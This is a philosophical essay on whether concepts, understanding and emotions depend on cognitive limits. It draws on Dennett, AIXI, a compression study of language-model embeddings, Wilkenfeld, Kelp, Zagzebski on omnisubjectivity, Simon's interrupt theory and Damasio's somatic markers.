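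The length of a description does not depend on who needs it, even though a short one is valuable only to someone with limited time or storage. Similarly, one road to the coast can be shorter than another even for a traveller who is in no hurry. If Dennett is right, limited minds don't invent the patterns their concepts pick out, and a mind without limits could recognise them too.

### Whether an unlimited agent would use the patterns

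An agent can recognise a pattern without having a reason to use it. Dennett says that observers choose between patterns on practical grounds. He imagines two people betting on a series of dots: Jones, who uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both can get rich, because Jones saves so much effort that he can place more bets. An agent that predicted every dot correctly and without effort would have no reason to copy either of them. Dennett accepts that predictions from physics are better than predictions from belief and desire, but says they usually need an enormous amount of computation. For an agent that could do this computation without effort, the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, would add nothing to prediction.

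Dennett's test may also be too strict. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* criticises it and argues instead that every pattern in data is evidence of some structure in the world. If so, an unlimited agent would see far more patterns than people have names for, and it would need some further reason to attend to "father" or "belief" in particular.

An agent that still has to learn about the world has a reason to use patterns, even if, like AIXI, it has unlimited computation. It can use past observations to predict the future only if the future resembles the past in some way. AIXI favours such resemblances because it gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program on which dogs generally bark is likely to be shorter than one that lists every bark separately. Extra memory or speed would not remove this need to generalise, because it comes from a lack of information. Premise 5 is therefore doubtful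 for any agent that can calculate without limit but does not already know everything.

An all-knowing agent doesn't need to generalise in order to predict, but it might still need to communicate. Dennett points out that his Martian can't compete or bet with a human without treating the human as having beliefs and desires. He also argues that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and desires, so they must have these concepts even if they fail to apply them to people. This is persuasive for beings who talk to one another, but less so for solitary agents. AIXI, for example, observes and predicts, but nothing in its formula represents AIXI itself as believing or wanting anything.

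Concepts might also exist because creatures have goals. In a LessWrong essay about how minds form and revise concepts, Kaj Sotala describes concepts as tools for getting rewards. He would expect a creature that can reach food from any of four places to develop a common concept for being in one of those places. He also gives the example of a program that learned to play the video game Space Invaders and represented two screens in similar ways if they were likely to lead to similar scores, even when they looked quite different. He adds that people form concepts out of curiosity too, although what they are curious about seems to depend partly on what they find rewarding.

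In Sotala's examples, the creature or program ignores differences that don't affect its reward, as the caretaker with two keys does. But an unlimited agent could work out the result of trying each key in each door and choose correctly every time. It would use the same key for all four upstairs doors without representing them as a group. Wanting to open doors gives it no reason to have the concept "upstairs". It would have a reason to have a concept if it wanted something it could describe only by using that concept, such as its father's happiness.

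Sotala also considers physicists, who learn from quantum mechanics that location may not be fundamental or well-defined. Very few conclude that it is safe to jump from a sixth-floor window. They keep the everyday concept of location because they still want to stay healthy and see their friends. People can evidently learn a more detailed description of the world without giving up a simpler one, so the woman who learned every physical fact about her father could still think of him as her father. But physicists also need everyday concepts because they can't calculate a fall particle by particle, so their example doesn't show whether they would keep those concepts if they could.

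So an all-knowing agent may have little use for many human concepts, but it is much harder to argue that it would lack them. Suppose it knows that a million different finger movements would all have placed the same order for 500 shares. It then knows that these movements are alike in that respect, and having a concept here means representing different things as alike for some purpose. Someone defending the view that concepts exist only because minds are limited could restrict the agent's knowledge to the positions of particles and the laws that govern them, and deny that it draws any further conclusions. But such an agent would not know something true about the stock market, so it would still have a cognitive limit.

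### How compressed human concepts are

A defender might drop the claim about all-knowing agents and argue only that human meaning consists in compression. Whatever a mind without limits got from its representations would then be something else. The comparison by Shani and colleagues is relevant to this claim about people because they tried to measure how efficiently human concepts compress.

They took their human data from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people judged how well things fitted a category, for example whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. For comparison, they used more than 40 language models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which gives the word a position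 relative to other words. They used the k-means algorithm to group the items into clusters based on these positions.

The clusters matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average model reached about 0.55 at its best layer. Size made little difference. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models a hundred times larger. The models were much worse at reproducing which members of a category people find typical. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

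To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues adapted the rate-distortion formula:

$$\mathcal L=I(X;C)+\frac{\beta}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\ \sum_{e_i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category, $C$, gives about which of the $|X|$ items it is. Dividing eight items into two equal groups gives one bit, and putting each item in its own group gives three, as with the doors. The second term is the average squared distance between each item's embedding, $e_i$, and the centre of its category, $\bar e_c$. The weight $\beta$, which they set to 1, corresponds to $\lambda$. A lower total means more efficient compression.

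The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories at every number of clusters tried. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that retain more nuance and support flexible reasoning. They also report that efficiency did not predict how well a model did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although their two correlation coefficients, −0.20 and 0.51, have opposite signs.

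If this conclusion is right, human meaning is not simply a matter of compressing as much as possible. But the comparison is weaker than it looks. The k-means algorithm reduces the squared distances in the second term, which gives the models' clusters an advantage on the measure that decides the result. Those distances also come from the models' embeddings, and a human category could be loosely clustered in those embeddings yet still group together the things people need to treat alike. The study also excludes models whose embeddings are not public, such as GPT-5 and Claude. It shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in the embeddings it tested, but leaves open whether those categories are efficient for human purposes.

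Someone who thinks meaning is compression could therefore say that Shani and colleagues used the wrong measure of error, and that human concepts would look efficient with the right one. That may be true, but the formula can't determine which compression is best without a measure of error, and it does not supply one. In the example of the doors, the colleague can send the same one-bit message whether there are eight keys or two. The message is good only if the caretaker doesn't need to tell the four upstairs doors apart, and that depends on the locks. Similarly, forgetting the colour of her father's jumper is a much less serious error for the woman than confusing him with a stranger who looks like him. If storing information took no resources, she could remember the jumper as well, but it still wouldn't matter to her as much as who was wearing it.

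## Whether complete knowledge would include understanding

Suppose the woman's father is afraid of flying. She may know this because he always takes the train, but not know why he is afraid. If she then learns that he was once on a plane that lost an engine, she can explain his fear and guess that he wouldn't enjoy a helicopter ride either. But if she has always loved flying, she may still not know what it is like for him when the cabin doors close.

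At least in people, knowing that something is so, grasping why it is so and knowing what an experience is like can therefore each occur without the others. If an all-knowing mind could have every fact and still lack the other two, it might know everything that happened to the father yet understand very little of his life.

### Grasping why

A gas is a simpler case than a father. A sealed cubic box that holds one litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, and the air presses on the walls because molecules keep bouncing off them. Take a molecule of mass $m$ that approaches one wall at speed $v$. It bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a push of $2mv$. It then has to cross the box and return before it hits that wall again, a distance of $2L$ if each side has length $L$. It therefore hits the wall $v/2L$ times a second and exerts an average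 force of $mv^2/L$. Adding up the force from all $N$ molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure, $P$:

$$P=\frac{N\,\overline{mv^2}}{V}=\frac{NkT}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the box, and the bar marks an average over all the molecules. That average equals the temperature, $T$, measured from absolute zero, times a fixed number, $k$. This is the ideal gas law. Anyone who knows it can work out that warming the box from 27°C to 57°C (300 to 330 degrees above absolute zero) raises the pressure by a tenth.

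Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more information, of a kind useful in the context, from a shorter and accurate description. They also need some idea of which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld compares himself with students who have just crammed for a logic exam. They may be able to recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he couldn't, but he can rebuild it from a few rules. A student he knew memorised an entire proof to save time in an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. Similarly, a pupil who has memorised the pressures in a thousand boxes can't give the pressure in a new one, which a pupil who knows the gas law could work out from three numbers.

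In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) proposes that people understand something as well as possible if they know everything about it and their knowledge is fully connected, and that they understand it better the closer they come to this. He imagines someone who knows four facts about a strip of blue litmus paper: a sample turned it red, only acids do that, the sample is an acid, and the paper turned red because the sample is an acid. This person heard each fact from a different informant in a different language and has not yet put them together. Kelp thinks such a person understands little or nothing of what happened. To understand it, they would have to base their belief that the sample is an acid on the first two facts, and connect the rest in the same way.

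Kelp's ideal also includes knowing why wrong explanations are wrong. A student learns from a teacher that heavy and light objects fall with the same acceleration, and why. She then hears the Aristotelian theory that heavier objects fall faster, and can't tell which to believe. Finally she comes across Galileo's thought experiment, in which someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier objects fell faster, the light stone would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because it weighs more. The student now understands falling better than she did at the start, although she accepts the same explanation.

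### What an unlimited agent would grasp

A mind like Laplace's demon could know the position and velocity of every molecule in the box, about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> numbers, and find the pressure by adding up the impacts. If it did only this, then by Wilkenfeld's measure it would understand the pressure less well than the pupil does, because it would use an enormous description to produce one number. It would also fall short of Kelp's ideal, because it would not have connected the pressure to the temperature.

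But the demon could also have the gas law. Wilkenfeld says in a note that God can understand things, and presumably does, because infinite information would include both compressed and uncompressed versions. He makes the same point about people with excellent memories. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he also understands multiplication, because he could work the table out by repeated addition.

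One of Wilkenfeld's arguments relies on human cognitive limits. He says that when we credit someone with understanding heat, we must be crediting them with a mental state that fits inside a human head. Heat involves far too many molecules for a person to represent each one, so the mental state must be simpler than heat itself. This argument is persuasive for people, but if a mind could represent every molecule, the argument gives no reason to expect that mind's understanding to be simpler than heat.

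Wilkenfeld's reasons for valuing compression also apply mainly to minds with limited storage or knowledge. Compression saves storage and guards against overfitting, which is fitting a rule so closely to past measurements that it reproduces their errors and predicts future measurements badly. An all-knowing mind can store everything and already knows the future measurements, so it would not need compact representations for either purpose, even if it had them.

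The two accounts disagree about an agent Kelp describes, who knows everything, including what follows from what, but is completely passive and cannot draw an inference or make a prediction. He thinks this agent understands everything. He uses the case against an earlier theory of Wilkenfeld's, but it is also a problem for the view that understanding is compression, because the agent cannot generate one piece of information from another. Malfatti (2022) partly agrees with Kelp, denying that ideal understanding requires novel predictions.

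Kelp's agent is a poor example of an unlimited mind, however, because being unable to draw an inference is a cognitive limit. An agent with unlimited computation could derive the gas law from the motions of the molecules, even if it never needed to.

The case bears more on the God of classical theism. According to Thomas Aquinas, God sees all things together and does not reason from one to another. If so, it is unclear whether any of God's beliefs rest on others, as Kelp's ideal requires. Kelp could reply that one belief can rest on another without being reasoned from it. He also doubts that an all-knowing mind could have disconnected knowledge. Such a mind would be oddly irrational if it believed something only because a witness said so, while also knowing exactly what the witness saw.

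The accounts are compatible. *Compressing Graphs* combines them in a model where the content of understanding is a network of connections that a mind can compress. An unlimited agent could have the whole network and every useful summary of it.

### Useful falsehoods

The ideal gas law deliberately makes the false assumption that molecules are points that take up no room and do not attract one another. The law is still accurate to well within one per cent for air at everyday pressures, but it is badly wrong for carbon dioxide at room temperature and fifty times atmospheric pressure.

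The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as having no size. It also leaves out where each molecule is, but leaving something out is different from saying something false. For someone who only wants to know the pressure, this omission is goal-relative abstraction, which loses nothing they need. An agent without limits could abstract in this way and still believe only truths. It is less clear why such an agent would use molecules that have no size, or the frictionless planes of school physics.

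The philosopher Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), argues that "felicitous falsehoods" like these contribute to understanding and are not just defects that scientists tolerate. She compares them to a tailor's swatch, which draws attention to the colour and weave of a cloth but not to the size of the roll. Similarly, the ideal gas draws attention to a feature it shares with real gases, whose pressure also depends on how many molecules there are and how energetically they move. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), links such falsehoods to human limits. The world has too many interacting causes for scientists to take in at once, so they use idealisations to bring out the causal patterns that interest them.

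Other philosophers deny that the falsehoods contribute to understanding. Wilkenfeld reports that Kareem Khalifa, for example, rejects Elgin's claim that the gas law shows how false premises can produce understanding. Wilkenfeld is at least moderately convinced that the inaccuracies play no part in understanding. His own definition requires accuracy, though he says he could drop the requirement.

An unlimited agent would not need idealisations to make a calculation manageable or to keep its attention on the main causes, because it could allow for the size and pull of every molecule without losing track of those causes. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) treats accuracy and intelligibility as separate ways in which understanding can be good, and ties intelligibility to what someone can do with a representation. People often have to give up some accuracy to get a description they can use,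 which an agent would never have to do if it could use the exact description just as easily.

Even so, comparing real air with the ideal gas shows that the size of the molecules makes almost no difference to the pressure in the box. An all-knowing agent would know this too, since it would know what the pressure would be if the molecules had no size. It could think about the ideal gas without believing in it, as physicists do. Any mind could therefore use idealisations to see what makes a difference and what doesn't, but only limited minds have to calculate with them in place of the truth. If Potochnik is right about why scientists idealise, human science would look very different without human limits, but a mind with the exact account would not necessarily understand less.

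### What it is like to be afraid

There is presumably nothing it is like to be a litre of air, so someone who understands why it behaves as it does may be missing nothing. But the father on the plane has experiences, which this kind of understanding might leave out. In *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski retells the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact from black-and-white books and television. When she finally leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts.

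Zagzebski does not rely on that conclusion. She leaves open whether Mary learns anything, but argues that Mary's state of mind has changed either way, and that an all-knowing being would have to know what that change consists of.

Unlimited computation might not help Mary, because her trouble isn't slow reasoning or a bad memory. If she learns something when she leaves the room, her knowledge was incomplete before, so she had a cognitive limit. The story shows at most that a mind could know all of physics and still not know what red looks like. It leaves open whether a mind could learn what red looks like without seeing it.

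In 1978 the philosopher David Blumenfeld argued that, for fear, the experience itself is indispensable. His argument is about God, and Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, restates it. With the belief in danger spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. An all-knowing being fully grasps the concept of fear.
2. Nobody can fully grasp the concept of fear without having felt fear.
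3. To feel fear is to believe oneself in danger.
4. A God who is necessarily all-powerful and all-knowing could never be in danger, or wrongly believe that he was.

Therefore no such God exists.

A similar argument applies to frustration, since an all-powerful being never meets an obstacle to its will. The word "necessarily" matters because a God who had become all-powerful only recently might remember feeling fear. Nagasawa adds that the second premise must be a necessary truth. If it just happened to be true, an all-powerful God could make it false and understand fear without ever feeling it.

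The third premise is doubtful even for people. Someone with a phobia may be terrified of a spider they know is harmless, and parents are often afraid for a child when they themselves are safe.

What keeps Blumenfeld's God from fear is mainly his power, so the argument doesn't show that a mind would fail to understand fear just because it had no cognitive limits. The mind would also have to be invulnerable. (Whether complete knowledge would leave a vulnerable mind any fear is a separate question.)

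### Grasping fear without having been afraid

In a 2002 paper, Torin Alter suggested three ways God might come to grasp fear, and Nagasawa objects to all of them. In one, God might perceive his creatures' fear directly, for example when someone dwells on it in silent prayer. But many theologians since the early Church have held that God cannot share human suffering. God is also supposed to depend on nothing outside himself, yet his complete knowledge would then depend on the existence of creatures who feel fear.

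God might instead know the components of fear and work out what they would be like together. Nagasawa finds it unclear what these components are, and philosophers disagree about whether states such as fear can be broken down at all. The proposal also requires God to reason from the parts to the whole, which a God who sees everything at once does not do.

Alter's remaining suggestion is the most useful for thinking about unlimited agents in general. Suppose a neurosurgeon operates on a sleeping patient who has never seen red, and puts the patient's brain into the state it would be in if they had. The patient wakes up knowing what red looks like. God could give himself a similar false memory of fear. Nagasawa replies that God traditionally has no body or brain to alter, and that a false memory seems to involve a false belief about the past. Alter had pointed out that God would know the memory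 was false. According to Nagasawa, God might still hold the false belief while knowing it to be false, and nobody has shown that false memories can occur without false beliefs. This last objection seems too strict, because people sometimes still vividly remember a childhood event after a parent has convinced them that it never happened.

Nagasawa's objections mostly rely on doctrines about God, such as that he has no body and doesn't reason. They don't apply to an unlimited agent with a body, which could work out what state would give it a memory of fear and put itself into that state. They also do little to support Blumenfeld's second premise. If the premise has to be a necessary truth, one possible exception refutes it, and the neurosurgeon's patient seems to be an exception to the same principle applied to colour. Nagasawa notes that Jackson, who invented Mary, rejects the principle for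 this reason.

### Experience from the inside

Zagzebski proposes that an all-knowing God must have "omnisubjectivity", a perfect grasp of every creature's experience from that creature's point of view. She argues that such a God must be able to tell any two experiences apart, including Mary's view of a red patch and someone else's view of the same patch. She holds that the only way to distinguish what experiences are like is to have them, so God must in some way have them all.

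Her model for this is human empathy. Suppose a friend's mother has died after years of quarrels between them. Empathising with the friend means imagining being the friend, whose grief is mixed with anger and guilt, while remaining aware that the feeling is a copy. This differs from imagining the death of one's own mother, who may have been easy to get on with. People empathise imperfectly, but God would have a complete and accurate copy of every conscious state, including those of bats and fish.

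According to Zagzebski, a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, but one can copy a judgment without making it. She uses the philosopher John Perry's example of a shopper trailing sugar from a torn sack. The shopper may see a woman in a mirror making a mess before realising, "I am making a mess." God could copy that thought and the shopper's embarrassment without judging that he himself had spilled any sugar.

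In the same way, God could feel the father's fear of flying without believing that he was in danger himself. But this is hard to reconcile with Blumenfeld's claim that fear requires a belief in danger. God would have only a copy of that belief, which Zagzebski doesn't count as a belief. If Blumenfeld is right about fear, even a perfect copy of it would therefore lack something essential to fear. If Zagzebski is right that copied fear really is fear, then fear doesn't require the belief, and Blumenfeld's argument fails at its third premise.

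Some experiences may also be impossible to share. Mary's experience of red might include an awareness of being Mary, which nobody else can have. Zagzebski answers that a copy of the experience could include a copy of this awareness. She doesn't discuss in the essay whether omnisubjectivity is compatible with God's other traditional attributes, and Nagasawa's objections to a God who learns about fear from his creatures seem to apply here as well.

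Zagzebski (2023), in a later book also called *Omnisubjectivity*, goes further and describes God as present in a person's pain and grasping it as that person does. In a subsequent article she concludes that God is a co-subject of every conscious state, and calls this a form of panentheism, the view that the world exists within God. Hasker (2025) notes, in another work titled *Omnisubjectivity*, that the Fathers of the early Church knew of no such attribute. If God shares the father's state instead of copying it, there is no gap between copy and original, but it is harder to see how God avoids sharing the father's mistaken belief that the plane is about to crash.

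### Two conclusions about human life

Someone who thinks understanding depends on cognitive limits might claim that an unlimited agent could not understand human life, or only that it could not understand it the way humans do. The weaker claim is very likely true, because people get to know one another through partial pictures and guesses, and an agent that knew everything would not. But people also understand the same things in different ways. Someone who learned English at forty may understand a sentence differently from a native speaker, though both understand it.

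A defender of the stronger claim would need to find something in human life that only a limited mind can grasp. Suspense is probably the best candidate, because it consists partly of not knowing. Suppose the father waits a week for a biopsy result, and an all-knowing agent knows from the start that the lump is harmless. The agent cannot be in suspense about the result, so it could not wait through that week as he does.

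But once the father gets the good news, he can't be in suspense about it either, and he still understands what the week was like. The defender could reply that he understands it because he lived through it, while the agent has never had to wait for any news. This reply is Blumenfeld's second premise with suspense in place of fear, and it faces the same objection. If a patient could wake from an operation knowing what red looks like, an agent could presumably acquire a memory of waiting without ever having waited. It would know the memory was false, just as the father now knows he was never ill.

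The defender could also make the stronger claim true by definition. Wilkenfeld allows that understanding might be characteristically human, and if "understanding" refers only to something limited minds do, no unlimited agent understands anything. But that definition would give the father little reason to complain. If an agent knew why he was frightened that week and what the fear was like, he could hardly say that having already seen his results kept it from understanding him.

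## Emotions as a solution to limited attention and time

An agent could know exactly what the father's fear was like and still have no use for fear. According to premise 3, people have a use for it because they cannot work everything out. Researchers have proposed several ways emotions might make up for limited time and attention. Other accounts of emotion give these limits no role.

### An interrupt for urgent events

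*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) treats the human mind as a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. Such a mind can pursue many goals by putting them in a queue. It works on one until it succeeds, gets a good enough result, runs out of time or runs out of things to try, and then starts on the next. A queue works well if the goals take up only a small part of the available time and each arises well before it must be met. For example, people get hungry long before they starve, so they can usually finish a game of chess before eating.

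A queue fails when something can't wait. Simon's remedy is an interrupt, which requires a process that monitors for urgent conditions while the mind is busy with other things and can set the current activity aside. The urgency can come from unexpected events, bodily needs or alarming associations in memory.

Suppose the woman is driving her father to the airport. Her main goal is to arrive by noon, and it includes smaller ones, such as finding the right exit. Then she smells smoke. In a simple queue, "find out what is burning" would have to wait behind the exit, the car park and the check-in desk. With Simon's mechanism, something else happens:

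1. A process that runs alongside the driving picks up the smell.
2. Because the smell is strong and unexpected, it interrupts the whole hierarchy of goals instead of joining the queue.
3. New goals take over, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder and getting her father out.
4. Her heart speeds up. Simon takes this arousal to be a result of the interruption, and the feeling of fear to be a result of the arousal.
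5. When the danger is over, she resumes the journey or gives it up.

If the smoke thickens and the driver's father keeps shouting, new interruptions may break up the actions she is taking to stop the car. Simon thinks emotion becomes disruptive in this way when its causes are both intense and persistent. Otherwise it is mostly useful, and practice reduces the need for it. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled one can talk while riding. Similarly, a driver who is used to her old heater giving off a burning smell every autumn may just open a window.

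The theory explains fright well, including why it fades with familiarity. It fits grief less well, because someone who grieves for months isn't responding to an urgent need. Simon concedes in a footnote that the theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion people can feel when listening to music. An interrupt alone also isn't enough for an emotion, since one of his own examples is a computer model of rote learning that breaks off to attend to each new syllable, presumably without feeling any emotion.

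With unlimited attention, the woman would not need an interrupt, since she could give her full attention to driving, talking and watching for smoke at the same time. AIXI has no interrupt either. It recalculates the best action in every cycle, so smoke would be just one more observation. But the woman would still have only one car, which can't both stop and carry on to the airport. An unlimited mind with a single body would have to change course as abruptly as she does, though it would never have to stop thinking about anything.

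### Robots with several motives

If Simon is right about why people need interrupts, other agents with the same limits should need them too. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued that emotions come from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, even in imagination, it can disturb the processes that other motives have started. The smoke threatens the woman's wish to keep her father safe, and this disturbs her planning to be on time.

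In *Emotions*, a message to an internet newsgroup, Sloman (1990) credits Simon with the key idea that an intelligent agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world it largely can't predict, needs mechanisms that can "incidentally" produce emotional states. On this view, a robot could have emotions without anyone designing it to, and those emotions need not be useful. Similarly, a road network that lets thousands of cars move freely also makes traffic jams possible, although nobody wanted them.

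Sloman thought that an agent would also have to monitor its own states to *feel* an emotion. To feel nausea or be startled, it would need a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he saw no reason why an almost disembodied intelligence couldn't be excited about a mathematical discovery and sorrowful when it failed. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, later planned an agent with some features of human motives.

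Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, is more cautious. He reports a common belief that robots need something like emotion to narrow down their options, because there would otherwise be too many to consider. But he points out that emotion in living things is part of an evolved biological system that goes back to the movements of single cells, so adding a human-like version to a robot would not be straightforward. Sloman could accept this about nausea, but he and Moss differ more over the disappointed mathematician. If Sloman is right, its sorrow depends on how its motives interact and hardly at all on its ancestry.

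### Which facts to ignore

Once the smoke has interrupted her, the woman has to decide what to do. She knows many facts that might matter, such as how full the tank is, what her father had for breakfast and how many bridges they have crossed, but she has no time to check them all.

Dennett illustrated the difficulty, which philosophers call the frame problem, with a robot that had to get its spare battery out of a room with a bomb in it. The robot had just proved that moving the battery would not change the colour of the walls, and was starting on another proof, when the bomb went off. Its successor was still listing irrelevant facts to ignore when its bomb went off.

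In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions are nature's solution to limited attention and time, because they settle what stands out before reasoning begins. A frightened driver thinks about doors, seat belts and the lorry behind her, not about breakfast. The philosopher Seager, who develops the idea, writes that emotions focus attention on what is relevant quickly and without effort.

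Emotions can also focus attention on the wrong thing. A driver who panics about a wasp may forget the road. Juliette Vazard denies that emotions have the function of tracking the most important features of a situation, so on her view the panic is not faulty just because it distracted the driver from the road. Misdirected attention is still a problem for de Sousa, whether or not emotions have that function, because they can solve the frame problem only if they usually lead people to ignore the right facts.

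The proposal also treats two tasks as one. The first is to find the relevant facts quickly, which an agent with unlimited computation could do by checking every fact. The second is to make some facts matter more than others. A complete list of the consequences of pulling over might include that her father survives and that a beetle on the hard shoulder dies. Calculation can't turn this list into a reason to pull over unless the agent already values her father's life above the beetle's.

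Emotions could also do this second job for an unlimited mind, although a preference without feeling could do it too. Seager's account of value does not seem to depend on slow thinking. He holds that the mind projects values onto what it experiences, but that these values depend on what the surroundings offer a creature or threaten it with. The smoke would threaten her father's life no matter how fast she could think.

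### Deciding without emotional signals

The neurologist Antonio Damasio makes the stronger claim that people can't decide well about their own lives without emotional signals, which he calls somatic markers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion*, the brain uses these markers to monitor how the body has responded in the past and would respond in imagined situations. An option that once ended badly might bring back a sinking feeling in the stomach, and the person would reject that option without further thought.

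In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes. The man drove to the laboratory on icy roads, saw the car ahead skid into a ditch, and calmly drove over the same patch of ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for another visit. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each one, until Damasio told him to come on the second date, which he accepted at once. His lack of fear may have kept him from braking and skidding on the ice, but he also had nothing to stop him from deliberating about the dates.

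The best-known test of Damasio's claim is a card game called the Iowa gambling task. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave it to ten healthy people and six patients with damage in this area. Each player received $2,000 in play money and turned over 100 cards, choosing from any of four decks each time. Every card in decks A and B won $100, and every card in C and D won $50. Some cards also carried penalties, which were much larger in A and B. After penalties, ten cards from A or B lost $250 on average, while ten from C or D gained $250.

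The researchers measured how much the players' skin sweated before each choice. After 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, they asked the players what was going on in the game. By about the tenth card, the healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from A or B, and they soon started to avoid those decks, although their answers showed no sign that they knew why. By about card 50, they all had a hunch that A and B were riskier. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain the game, and the other three still chose well. Three of the patients could explain it too, but they kept choosing badly. None of the patients sweated in anticipation.

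Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, suspected that such general questions had missed much of what the players knew. They asked healthy players to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and say which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. The players identified the good decks more reliably than they chose them. When they did choose well, their answers nearly always showed enough knowledge to explain the choice. The game therefore gives little reason to think that bodily signals guide people before they know which choice is better.

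Damasio could give up the claim that the signals work unconsciously, since his theory doesn't require it. The patients who understood the game and still lost are better evidence for his theory. But Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*, found another possible explanation. In the original order, decks A and B pay out several times before the first penalty, so players learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. When Fellows and Farah moved the penalties to the beginning, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble changing a learned preference rather than lack emotional signals.

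Even if Damasio is right about people, his claim doesn't apply to a mind that can calculate what people have to judge by feeling. An agent that knew the payoffs would know that decks A and B lose $25 a card on average and that C and D gain $25. If it also knew the order of the cards, it could do better by taking the early wins from A and B and leaving before the first big penalty.

### Emotions made from concepts

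Damasio thinks emotional signals help people choose. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives emotion an earlier role, in keeping the body supplied with what it needs. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain has to predict those needs because reacting afterwards would be slow and wasteful. For example, it raises blood pressure before a person stands up. It bases its predictions on past experience, which it organises into concepts.

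On this theory, the smell of smoke makes the woman's brain draw on physically different earlier episodes, such as a fire drill, a burnt pan and a film about a car crash. They all call for roughly the same response. Her concept of fear summarises them, prepares her heart and muscles, and makes sense of the sensations that follow. If the summary fits, she experiences fear. With a different concept, she could have experienced similar sensations as something else. Barrett, for example, once took a fluttering stomach on a date for attraction, then went home and found she had the flu.

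A 1962 experiment fits this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline and put them in a room with an actor who acted either angry or silly and euphoric. People's moods tended to follow the actor's. Later research found distinct bodily profiles for a few emotions, according to the same encyclopedia. But *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) analysed 202 studies and found so much variation within each emotion that no consistent bodily pattern identified it.

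Basic-emotion theorists deny that people need to learn concepts before they can have emotions. Paul Ekman argued that evolution equipped all human populations with "affect programs", complex responses that operate below consciousness. The basic emotions are usually listed as happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Studies of infants give this view some support. Newborns grimace at bitter tastes, and *The Facial Expression of Anger in Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Stenberg, Campos and Emde, 1983) reported angry faces when someone repeatedly took away a baby's biscuit. Research on animals provides further support. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that young rats still played together after he had removed their cortex, the part of the brain most associated with complex learning.

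Barrett can reply that infants and rats have something simpler than emotion, which she calls affect, meaning that they feel pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or worked up. Some evidence from infants supports her. Camras, Oster and colleagues (2007), in *Do Infants Show Distinct Negative Facial Expressions for Fear and Anger?*, frightened and frustrated eleven-month-olds and found no distinct facial expressions for the two situations. But the babies' other behaviour did differ, which suggests that they were in different states.

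Part of this dispute is about what to call an emotion. The broad definition used here doesn't require concepts, so a rat that freezes when it smells a cat is probably having an emotion. If so, not every emotion depends on a learned summary of experience. Barrett's account is more plausible for emotions such as guilt, since it is hard to feel guilty without some idea of having done wrong.

### Emotions as judgements or perceptions of value

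If someone asked the woman why she was afraid, she would probably say that the car might be on fire with her father in it, rather than mention her heart or her past experience of smoke. Many philosophers start from such answers. The Stoics identified emotions with judgements about what is valuable, and Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum defend modern versions of this view. On this view, anger at someone, for example, is the judgement that they have wronged you.

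Nussbaum develops the view in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), partly through her grief for her mother. On her account, the grief was the judgement that someone enormously important to her was gone. She argues that in making such judgements, people acknowledge how much they need things they don't control. That makes neediness essential to emotion, but neediness is not a cognitive limit. A daughter with a perfect memory and unlimited computing power could still need her mother. Her judgement need not be rough or hasty either, and could include every detail of her mother's life.

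The view has trouble with phobias, as does Blumenfeld's premise that fear requires a belief in danger. The father may be sure that his plane is safe and still be terrified. Other philosophers therefore compare emotions to perceptions. The plane still strikes him as dangerous, much as two lines in a familiar illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them as equal. Emotion Researcher's *The Rationality of Emotion*, a profile of de Sousa, presents his 1987 book as an alternative to theories based on judgement and belief.

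On this view, the father's state is a perception of danger because it presents the plane as dangerous. Human perception leaves out a great deal, but a more detailed perception could present the plane the same way.

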